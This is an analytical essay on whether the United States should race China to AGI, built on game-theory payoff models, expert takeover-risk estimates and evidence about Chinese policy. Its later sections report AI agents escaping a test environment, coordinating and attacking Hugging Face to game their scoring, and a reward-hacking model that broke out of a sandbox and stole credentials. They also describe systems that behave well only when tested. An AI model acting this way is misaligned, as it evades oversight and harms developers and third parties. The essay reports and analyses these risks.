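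In the paper's own example of a state that builds superintelligence anyway, holding back requires even more trust. The state has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds, and it counts a Chinese project as equally disastrous, so it should hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that China won't build. The same paper therefore supports thresholds of both 11% and 90%. The difference comes from how well building turns out for the state. In the example, it has a 90% chance of success whatever China would have done, but in the table it gets only 2 points out of 10 if it builds alone and 1 if both countries build.

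*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* points out that the cost of losing the race never turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, and the formula above doesn't include that cost. But the cost does affect how sure the United States must be that China will hold back before it should do the same. Suppose the risk of takeover is 30%, takeover is nine times as bad as victory is good, and the United States has an even chance of winning a mutual race. If losing is as bad as winning is good, the United States should hold back when it is more than 26% sure that China will. If losing is five times as bad, the threshold rises to 51%. People who fear a Chinese victory can therefore accept that the game is a trust dilemma and still reasonably want to race.

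### Four versions of the payoffs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma above and change one payoff at a time as their argument proceeds:

| What the payoffs represent | Both hold back | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A mutual race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| A lead may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
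| Restraint brings cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because they think racing makes several catastrophes more likely. Besides takeover and war, these include misuse of AGI by whoever controls it, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual, unintended transfer of power to AI systems. The lower value makes a mutual race worse for both countries, but racing is still each country's better choice whatever the other does. If the rival races, racing beats holding back by 1 to 0, and if the rival holds back, racing alone still beats mutual restraint.

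Next they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the country that reaches AGI first might not gain a decisive advantage. Racing alone is then worth the same as mutual restraint. They write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true in the strict sense, since it isn't better in every case. But it is still weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. The United States should therefore race unless China is certain to hold back, in which case both choices are equally good.

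They count loss of control, which an intelligence explosion would make more likely, among the reasons a lead might not be decisive. But an AI takeover would be much worse than an indecisive lead. If they had lowered the payoff for racing alone by even a fraction of a point more to reflect this, mutual restraint would have scored higher, and the game would already have been a trust dilemma.

Instead they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. They argue that countries that aren't racing could work together on safety, and perhaps deter each other from starting a race. This produces a trust dilemma, in which the United States should hold back if it is more than one-third sure that China will. But holding back now includes an effective agreement or deterrent, whereas at the start it could mean that each country simply slowed down by itself. Anyone who doubts that such an arrangement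 is possible has no reason to accept the extra two points.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters, so a threshold of one-third is just an illustration. They also decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, even though all four sets of payoffs favor racing in that case. One reason is that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, a difference the payoffs don't reflect.

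### When American policy changes Chinese policy

The thresholds so far assume that China's choice is unaffected by what the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead think a country that refrains from racing makes its rivals substantially less likely to race, and their conclusion depends heavily on this claim.

Let a be the chance that China holds back if the United States does, and b the chance that China holds back if the United States races. Using the payoffs in which racing is weakly dominant, holding back is worth 3a and racing is worth 3b + (1 − b), or 1 + 2b. So the United States should hold back when

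a > (1 + 2b) / 3.

If China ignores American policy, a and b are equal, so this can never be true. If China always races when the United States does, b is 0 and a only has to be above one-third. The next table makes the same comparison for each set of payoffs.

| Payoffs | Chance of Chinese restraint needed if China ignores US policy | Chance needed if China always races when the US does |
|---|---|---|
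| The case for racing | Never enough | 67% |
| A mutual race is more dangerous | Never enough | 33% |
| A lead may not be decisive | Never enough | 33% |
| Restraint brings cooperation | 33% | 20% |

The United States can have good reason to hold back even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, both players choose once, at the same time, without seeing the other's choice. Each is tempted by the chance to race while the other holds back. But AGI takes years to build, and a large project is hard to hide. If China would soon discover an American race and join it, the United States can't expect to race alone for long.

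Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons why American restraint might influence China. First, if the United States races, Chinese leaders could conclude that they must race to avoid domination, or that mutual restraint is hopeless even when it isn't. Second, a United States that isn't racing has other ways to influence China, including agreements and threats.

An American race could therefore be a self-fulfilling prophecy. The United States races because it expects China to race, China sees this and races too, and American leaders conclude that they were right. Mateusz, who wrote about AI races for the research group Convergence Analysis, thinks the "Manhattan Project" that the congressional commission recommended could start the race it was meant to answer. He says the original Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki led the Soviet Union to build its own nuclear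 weapons. But the Soviet Union had begun its own project during the war. American work on the bomb encouraged that project, but American restraint might not have prevented it.

The prediction that China will race can be self-fulfilling only if China would otherwise have held back. That would be the case if China were in a trust dilemma, or if its leaders hadn't yet thought much about AGI and an American project drew their attention to it. If China sees a prisoner's dilemma and thinks it could race in secret, it will race anyway. Supporters of racing usually say that China will race whatever the United States does, which in the model means that a and b are both close to zero.

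China's reaction could also be another reason to race. Chinese leaders might treat American restraint as a chance to overtake the US, or might give up if the American lead looked too large to close. In either case, b would be greater than a.

### What the formal models add

Several recent papers have turned these arguments into formal models. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the think tank RAND, models two identical countries that each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate and spend less on reducing risk. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived downside of hurrying, both countries tend to accelerate. When the downside is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

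This resembles the forum post's result, but the RAND model assumes that exactly one country will build AGI. It can therefore help answer how fast to go, but not whether both countries should stop. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, finds that cooperation to prevent the spread of AGI could become possible once the model includes risks that accumulate over time.

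Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, offer a more detailed model of a moratorium on superintelligence. Dung is one of the co-authors. Each of two states can race, with a 15% chance of disaster if it wins, or pause to make its system safe. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a loss of control costs both states C. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

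| Assumptions | Racing is the only stable outcome if C is below | Pausing is the only stable outcome if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the states are in a trust dilemma. Uncertainty makes pausing more attractive because it reduces how much cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning. Most people would say extinction is more than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, so in the model, a mutual pause looks achievable.

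But it generously assumes that after a mutual pause, one of the two states still gets superintelligence, with no risk at all. If the pause slowed development just as much but left a 5% risk of disaster, the first threshold in the table would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7. Governments also act on how bad they believe a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm is growing, and point to open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes since 2023. This evidence shows that researchers and the American public are worried, but not how a president or general secretary would weigh takeover against victory.

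The model also covers a situation that the simpler games leave out. Suppose the United States has a 90% chance of winning if both countries choose the same policy. If there is little uncertainty, the winner takes all, and C is between about 1 and 3.7, the United States should pause even if China races, because it will probably win anyway. But China should race even if the United States pauses, because cutting corners is its only realistic chance of winning.

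Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much gloomier conclusion. He models two players who are already racing and must decide when to deploy AGI. Suppose deployment by either player has the same chance p of causing a disaster in which each loses D. Then a player who deploys first has an expected payoff of (1 − p) × (value of winning) − pD, and one who lets the other deploy has an expected payoff of (1 − p) × (value of losing) − pD. Because pD is the same in both, it cancels out, and making the disaster worse gives neither player a reason to wait.

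Tan's "suicide region" is the set of conditions in which rational players deploy AGI even though they expect it to do more harm than good. The region grows as the potential disaster gets worse, because more deployments become harmful while the incentive to be first stays the same. He expects the race to continue even after a smaller AI disaster, because the winner's prize would be as large as before.

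Tan explains that his result and the RAND model seem to conflict because they describe different moments. RAND's countries are deciding whether to start racing, whereas Tan's players assume that the opponent is already accelerating. If both could still stop, a player would compare deployment with a world where nobody deploys, and pD would no longer cancel. Tan's result therefore doesn't rule out a trust dilemma. His model does suggest that countries may have only a limited time to escape a race, because fear of disaster won't slow them down once each believes that the other is about to deploy.

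He proposes either making the deployer alone liable for a disaster, so that the cost no longer cancels out, or having the winner share its gains, so that coming second is less frightening. Liability seems hopeless between superpowers, since no court could make one pay. Sharing is more realistic, and both Aschenbrenner and Amodei suggested offering rivals some of AI's benefits. But a promise to share reassures China only if China believes the United States would keep that promise after winning.

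### Who is playing?

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same beliefs about the risks, but in practice they may not. Suppose a takeover is nine times as bad as victory is good, and American leaders put the chance of takeover at 30% while Chinese leaders put it at 5%. The United States is then in a trust dilemma, but China is in a prisoner's dilemma. If each side chooses without waiting for the other, China will race, and the United States will race too if it knows what Chinese leaders believe. So a race can start even if only one country thinks takeover is unlikely.

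A mistaken belief about the other side may be enough to start a race. If American leaders wrongly think that Chinese leaders dismiss the risk, they will expect China to race and will race themselves. Chinese leaders could draw a similar conclusion about the United States from Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins".

Leaders may also want different things from the people they govern. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power as a danger of building superintelligence, and for most citizens it is. But a president or party leader who expected to hold that power might see it as a benefit. If such a leader valued racing alone at 12 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma for that leader, even if nearly everyone else in both countries preferred mutual restraint. Tegmark expects leaders' self-interest to favor restraint instead, because no government wants a company to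 build something that could replace it. That gives governments a reason to stop private companies from building AGI, but a government that thinks it can control AGI may still build it.

Neither country acts as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration also has to win elections every four years, so it may choose a policy that helps it now and harms the country later. Abraham and colleagues describe overlapping races among states, companies and researchers. They mention that Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the AGI race. Google's competitors include other American companies, so it would have reason to hurry even if China had no AI industry. Chinese leaders might still mistake this commercial hurry for a national race and respond.

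A government can partly solve this problem at home, because companies don't need to trust one another if a law binds them all. Without such a law, restraint depends on each developer's own choice. If five rival developers each had an independent 90% chance of holding back, there would be a 59% chance that all five did. That is more than enough to make holding back the better choice under Katzke and Futerman's original payoffs, but not enough if holding back alone is worth −20.

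## How likely is an AI takeover, and does racing make it likelier?

Opponents of racing often quote estimates of how likely AI is to escape human control. These estimates describe the danger of building AGI at all. Someone deciding whether to race also needs to know how much of that danger would go away if the United States held back.

Let r be the chance of a takeover if the United States races, and s the chance if China builds AGI without an American rival. As before, q is the chance that China builds AGI if the United States holds back. Racing then adds r − qs to the risk of takeover, which can also be written as

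(r − s) + (1 − q)s.

Here r − s is the danger from hurrying, and (1 − q)s is the danger of building AGI when nobody else would have built it. Suppose r is 30% and s is 20%. If China is certain to build AGI, racing adds 10 percentage points, all from hurrying. If China has only a 50% chance of building it, racing adds 20 points, half of them from hurrying. So persuading someone who is sure that China will build AGI anyway takes evidence about r − s, rather than a high estimate of the danger of AGI.

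A takeover could happen in more than one way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a system whose developers unintentionally give it goals that conflict with human values. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so the system might learn to seek them, and it might succeed because it is at least as capable as the people trying to stop it. They also describe a slower route, in which each AI system does what its owner wants but competition pushes people to hand over more and more decisions to AI, until they can no longer change course. They add that either could happen long after someone builds the first AGI, even if its launch is safe.

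### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The most widely quoted estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In its October 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

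Different respondents saw different versions of the question, and the median rose to 10% when the question named people's inability to control AI as the cause. The two medians are inconsistent as probabilities, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster and can't be likelier than all the ways together. A difference between 5% and 10% in surveys like this may therefore reflect the wording more than respondents' views of the risk.

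AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses for researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median had risen to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

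The spread matters as much as the median. The essayist Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. He writes that outsiders can usually trust experts who agree, but that these experts can't agree on anything. The survey probably underrepresents employees of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The researchers also answered it more than a year before the incidents of 2026.

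Forecasters disagree even more. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, domain experts and people with strong forecasting records estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their answers ranged from at most about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. People who work on these dangers give high estimates. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential security gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. That figure covers all causes, not just AI, and people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to work on preventing one.

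Several researchers at AI companies gave personal estimates in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of these estimates, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* gives Neel Nanda's.

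| Who | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction within a decade | More than 10% |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Extinction | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment research, but he was giving his own view. *'AI could kill all humans'*, in Financial Express, reports that he thinks the risk from current models is low but worries because researchers have no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The non-profit Palisade Research interviewed Nanda and Irving for a video series. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje*, in SMARTmania, notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety teams are overrepresented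 among them.

Others won't give a number, or don't trust the one they give. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop deep learning, called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state their view in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

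A person's estimate of takeover risk doesn't reliably predict whether they support racing. Amodei proposed a strategy for winning despite his high estimate, and racing came out ahead in niplav's simulation even though niplav's estimate was also high.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question and got answers similar to people's. Language models learn from what people write, so their agreement with the researchers adds almost no evidence.

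### Why the estimates differ so much

Some estimates differ only because people are estimating different events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in spring 2026 about a catastrophe in which AI kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek. That is different from a takeover, which might kill nobody. An engineered virus could also kill a tenth of humanity without any AI system taking power. The AI Impacts question likewise includes disasters that people cause by using AI as a weapon.

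The estimates also differ in whether they assume that someone builds AGI. Suppose two researchers agree that AGI would have a 20% chance of ending in takeover. If one is sure that someone will build it this century and the other thinks there is only a 25% chance, they will put the risk of takeover this century at 20% and 5%. In the simple model, p is the risk if AGI is built, which is 20% for both researchers, so using a survey answer as p may set it too low. This is hard to correct for because researchers have no stable view of when AGI will arrive. In the 2024 survey, they gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could automate every occupation, the date was 2098.

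Some optimists may also assume that governments will ban or restrict dangerous AI, as one of Hanania's readers suggested. If so, it would be a mistake to cite their low estimates as a reason not to restrict it. Williams explicitly assumed the opposite, which is one reason his figure is so high.

The biggest remaining disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. If AI systems can quickly design much better ones, people may have only one chance to get alignment right, whereas slower progress would let them notice failures and fix them. Rendall and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad as one of the strongest critics of the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argues, among other things, that research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. They also mention sceptics who point out that even brilliant inventions have to go through procurement and production.

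No one has built AGI yet, so there are no past cases from which to calculate the probability of a takeover. An estimate of 10% summarizes someone's arguments and intuitions, unlike an insurer's 10%, which is calculated from thousands of accidents. The estimates show that a large share of the people who know AI best think the danger is serious, but not whether the probability is closer to 5% or 50%. In the simple model, the case for racing looks very different at those two values.

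We can learn even less about racing from these estimates. Williams gave 70% for a world without regulation or a slowdown, but to judge their effect we would also need his figure for a world with them. The closest thing to evidence in the surveys is a question from AI Impacts about which global pace of progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. About half of the researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but only a third would prefer to slow down. Some of the others may value the benefits of AI more, and some may think that slowing down wouldn't make AI any safer. The second view is the one that bears on whether racing makes a takeover more likely.

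### The argument from speed

Both sides can agree that racing adds some danger, but they disagree about how much.

A model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith helps explain why speed might matter. The capability frontier is how capable the most advanced AI systems are at a given time. The safety range is the range of capabilities that people know how to develop and use safely. As long as the frontier stays inside the safety range, people remain in control. Safety research widens the range, and capability restraint, the ability to slow or stop the frontier when necessary, keeps the frontier inside it.

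Racing speeds up AI development, so researchers have less time to study each generation of systems. They need time to find out how a system misbehaves, work out why, change its training and check that the change worked. If a new generation arrives before they finish, they may have to start again with a system that fails in different ways. Governments and companies also have less time to write rules and decide which jobs they can safely give to AI.

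Racing also weakens capability restraint. Suppose a test suggests that a new system is deceiving its developers. The result may be a false alarm, and finding out could take three months. A developer in a race may lose its place if it waits that long, so it will be more tempted than one without close rivals to continue or to look for a quick fix. The quick fix can be worse than doing nothing, because training a system until it passes a test may teach it to recognise the test, which removes the warning without fixing the problem.

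Coxon describes something similar inside the companies. International Business Times quotes him as writing that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first". This is one former employee's account, and it concerns competition between companies. An American decision not to race China would help only if it also restrained that competition.

A US pause would also have to slow the frontier. If the United States stopped and China was close behind, China would soon catch up and start advancing the frontier at its own pace. Safety researchers would gain only the time China took to catch up, plus any extra time if China hurried less without a rival.

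Hardly anyone has tried to estimate how much hurrying adds to the danger. niplav guessed that it adds 5 percentage points for China. In the simple model, if China is certain to build AGI, the difference would have to be far bigger to justify holding back.

### Does safety research need frontier systems?

Supporters of racing reply that alignment researchers need powerful systems to study and to use as assistants. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain, a method that works on a weak system may fail on a strong one. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and use it to align more powerful systems. Google DeepMind also hopes AI will help people oversee AI.

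If this is right, the safety range widens partly because the frontier moves. In a made-up example, capability is measured in levels, and the frontier is now two levels inside the safety range. Racing moves the frontier forward two levels a month, and a slower pace moves it one. The table shows how many levels AI can gain before it leaves the safety range.

| How safety research widens the range | Racing | Slower pace |
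|---|---|---|
| By 0.4 levels a month, whatever the frontier does | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| By half a level for every level the frontier gains | 4 | 4 |
| By both | 6.7 | 20 |

If progress in safety research depends only on the capability of the systems available, a slower pace delays the danger but doesn't reduce it, because AI leaves the safety range at the same level of capability either way. Supporters of racing need this assumption, which is quite extreme because it implies that researchers learn nothing from a second month with a system that they didn't learn in the first.

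If researchers need both good systems and time to study them, slowing down helps much more than it would if they needed only time. More generally, suppose the range widens by *a* levels per month plus *b* levels for each level the frontier gains, where *b* is less than 1. The frontier stays within the range if it moves no faster than *a* / (1 − *b*) levels per month. In the last row of the table, that limit is 0.8 levels per month. So the argument that safety research needs frontier systems can support a moderate pace as easily as a race. It counts most strongly against a long pause, when researchers might learn all they can from existing systems and then get stuck.

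AI assistants that can do safety research can also help make AI more capable. If they speed up both kinds of research tenfold, AI will still outgrow the available safety methods at the same level of capability, and people will have a tenth of the time to notice. Automation helps safety research catch up only if that research gets a larger share of the assistants' work or speeds up more than capabilities research. A company in a race has a reason to use its best systems to get ahead instead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for its alignment plan in 2024, and that it reportedly broke a promise to give the team 20% of the computing power it had secured.

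People also have to trust the assistant's work. A misaligned AI system could produce alignment research with flaws that its supervisors miss, and hurried supervisors would miss more of them. Evidence of the assistants' usefulness is mixed at best. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194*, a November 2026 issue of his weekly newsletter, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. A finding about one model doesn't settle the question, but it slightly weakens the hope that faster AI progress will improve safety research enough to offset the added risk.

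### Testing AGI before release

Some developers hope to avoid most of the danger by testing AGI in a sealed laboratory. They would try different ways of controlling the system there, and give it no real work until they were confident that one method was reliable. What they learned could also help a government decide which limits to demand in a treaty and how to enforce them.

Containing an advanced AI system in a laboratory is a reasonable plan if the laboratory really is sealed and the developers are willing to wait. But to gain a decisive advantage, a country must eventually let the system do research, design weapons or run factories, and the closer its rival is, the sooner it will want to. A capable system might also behave well only in situations it classifies as tests. Containment therefore makes the early stages safer, but much of the risk remains when the system is released.

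The plan also assumes that developers won't make a serious mistake during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI did.

### The incidents of 2026

During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research groups METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's invitation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack, SMARTmania reports. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them so that they could game the scoring. The researchers running the test didn't know what was happening, according to Bloomberg, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

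This is strong evidence against relying on containment. The agents were far weaker than a superintelligence would be, yet they escaped and cooperated in large numbers without their developers noticing. Anyone who put the chance of an escape during testing at 1% or 2% should raise it a lot, at least for labs that operate as OpenAI did in July.

The incident should change estimates of takeover less, because the agents were trying to get a good score and people regained control. If someone thought there was a 20% chance that current methods would fail to control AGI, and that an incident like this was twice as likely if they would fail as if they wouldn't, she should now put the chance at 33%. Someone who thinks careless testing would have led to such an incident in either case should hardly change her estimate. The incident should change estimates of r − s even less, because a company that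 was in no hurry might have made the same mistake.

Experimental evidence also suggests that a flaw in training can lead to dangerous behaviour elsewhere. In an August 2026 experiment described by Financial Express, developers trained a model in an environment where it could exploit weaknesses in the system that rewarded it. In later tests, the model broke out of a simulated sandbox, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure to complete its task. This was a controlled test, and the researchers had deliberately given the model a chance to cheat. If hurried developers overlook more of these flaws, racing raises the risk, though the experiment can't show by how much.

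In the autumn, METR published a report on how much AI is accelerating AI research, and Mowshowitz writes that many people then expected superintelligence much sooner. In September, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, had already seen a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. After the METR report, he spoke of a "material risk" of takeover within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz agrees that the danger in 2027 is real but thinks people changed their forecasts too much. If AI is speeding up AI research, researchers will have less time at each level even if no government decides to race. That raises both r and s, and makes any further loss of time more dangerous.

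### Signs of restraint

The companies' reactions bear on whether developers can slow down when they see a danger. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei's call in September to slow down. Irving thought this was too little. He said the companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another and could stop on their own. Meta delayed the launch of its Muse model for months, and its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, presents the delay as part of putting safety first.

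By early December, Amodei had set out what he wanted from AI legislation, and OpenAI had agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the company, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. OpenAI had also proposed a common measure of progress, based on how well its models predict text, that could help the industry control its pace.

These steps are some evidence that companies can show restraint despite competition, so they slightly lower the estimate of how much racing adds to the risk of takeover. A developer that delays a launch may still be building a stronger model, and companies that slow down voluntarily can speed up again. Outside evaluators could do more, because they might notice when AI is about to leave the safety range, but they would still need someone with the power to stop it.

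Wang's own emphasis has changed. In January 2025, when he ran the data company Scale AI, he told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. On 22 November 2026 he published an essay warning that superintelligence was arriving. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that he pointed to a recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, by an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude. He thinks AI research is much less demanding than that proof, so AI should soon be able to automate it.

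Meta's AI chief found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or of a system a thousand times as capable as humans in every field. He also called it "lazy" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and think only about making it safe, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He added that Mark Zuckerberg wants every laboratory to use most of its computing power for serving customers rather than for AI that improves itself.

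Wang's warning is more informative than the same warning from a lifelong critic because he campaigned to win the race. But he offered no new measurement of the risk and no probability, and a company that wants to catch up with its competitors has a commercial reason to ask them to slow down, so his essay should change estimates of the probability of takeover only slightly. He could also still want the United States to stay ahead of China while every developer stops short of unconstrained self-improvement. If other leaders came to share that view, they would be less likely to build AGI just because they expected someone else to.

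## Would China race if the US held back?

The simple model depends on q, the chance that China builds AGI if the United States holds back. People often argue instead about whether the Chinese government or Chinese companies are racing to AGI today, but that could change if the United States held back. A government that isn't racing now might start once the leader stopped, and one that was racing out of fear might stop too.

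China could also build AGI without racing, since its companies might develop it later at an ordinary commercial pace. Suppose they have a 10% chance of doing so in each year that the United States waits. Then q is 27% for a three-year pause and 65% for a ten-year one, so two people who disagree about q may just be assuming pauses of different lengths.

### Is the Chinese government racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China isn't racing to AGI. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought present methods were probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and it was unclear whether they wanted it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of large state investment in an AGI project like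 the Manhattan Project.

Chinese plans mostly treat AI as a way to make the economy more productive. The government's AI Plus initiative of August 2025 aims to spread AI applications through industry, and Transformer reports that it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A government that thinks of AI this way cares more about using it widely than about having it first.

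China's latest Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That is a weak commitment, and the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, but it may show that interest is growing. Rendall and colleagues, who think China isn't visibly racing, also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

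The Chinese government's use of chips is better evidence of whether it is racing than what it writes. China is short of advanced chips, so a government in a hurry to build AGI would probably take them from other users and give them to its best developer. Transformer found no concerted move of this kind. Beijing has even limited its companies' access to American chips. According to Alvin Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026), after Washington allowed the sale of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying it. Remarks by the US commerce secretary suggested that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China.

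This is strong evidence that China wasn't trying to reach AGI within a year or two. It is weaker evidence about the longer term, because a government preparing for a contest of ten or twenty years might well keep foreign chips out so that its own chipmakers have customers.

China's best-known developers also publish many of their models for anyone to download. If the government expected AGI to bring a decisive advantage, it would hardly let them give their work to the Americans. But the government didn't design this policy, which Graylin says grew out of commercial competition: Alibaba wanted to sell cloud services, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its models. Openness can also help a country that is behind win users from the leader. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng urges Beijing to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure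 to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI. He wants China to beat the United States in winning customers and influence, rather than in a race to AGI.

On the other hand, the Chinese state spends heavily on the things an AGI project would need. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a 1-trillion-yuan investment announcement by the state-owned Bank of China, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Chip factories and data centres would be just as useful for cars, phones and ordinary business software, so this spending would make it easier for China to race in future but is weak evidence that it plans to.

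The Chinese military is interested in AI as well. China's 2019 defence white paper said intelligent warfare was on the horizon. But better drones and targeting systems don't require AGI. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), also says the companies that build China's most advanced models are civilian and have few or no links to the military. That is hard to check from outside, and it could change quickly. Graylin stresses these companies' independence too, but acknowledges that the state can direct them when it thinks critical national interests are at stake.

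Much of the English-language case that China isn't racing comes from a small group of writers. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Triolo and Graylin have also written together. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent writers would be, though anyone can read the Chinese plans they cite.

People who say China is racing to AGI have published little evidence for it. Jacob Helberg, a member of the congressional commission that recommended an American AGI project, told Reuters in 2024 that "China is racing towards AGI". The commission's 793-page report mentions AGI only where it recommends racing, and contains no evidence for Helberg's claim. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to Transformer, but one official later concluded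 that the claim was a sales pitch.

China could still be racing in secret. Suppose someone put the chance of this at 30% before looking for evidence. If she thinks a secret project would leave public traces 70% of the time, finding none should lower her estimate to about 11%. If she thinks it would leave traces only 30% of the time, her estimate should fall only to about 23%. So people who agree about the public record can disagree about whether China is secretly racing because they disagree about how well it keeps secrets.

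### What do Chinese companies want?

The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI. Transformer notes that they invest far less in it than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a passage saying that the actual race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

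Some Chinese researchers think AGI must be able to act in the physical world. They include Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of computing's highest prize, the Turing Award. American companies, by contrast, mostly expect to reach AGI by training language models with more computing power. If Zhu and Yao are right, China's investment in robots and factories could bring it closer to AGI than its spending on data centres suggests.

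Spending also depends on what companies can afford, not just what they want. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer that Chinese developers are racing for efficiency, adoption and physical integration, partly because they lack chips. But efficiency helps with AGI too, since a company that learns to train good models with less compute can do more with every chip it gets later.

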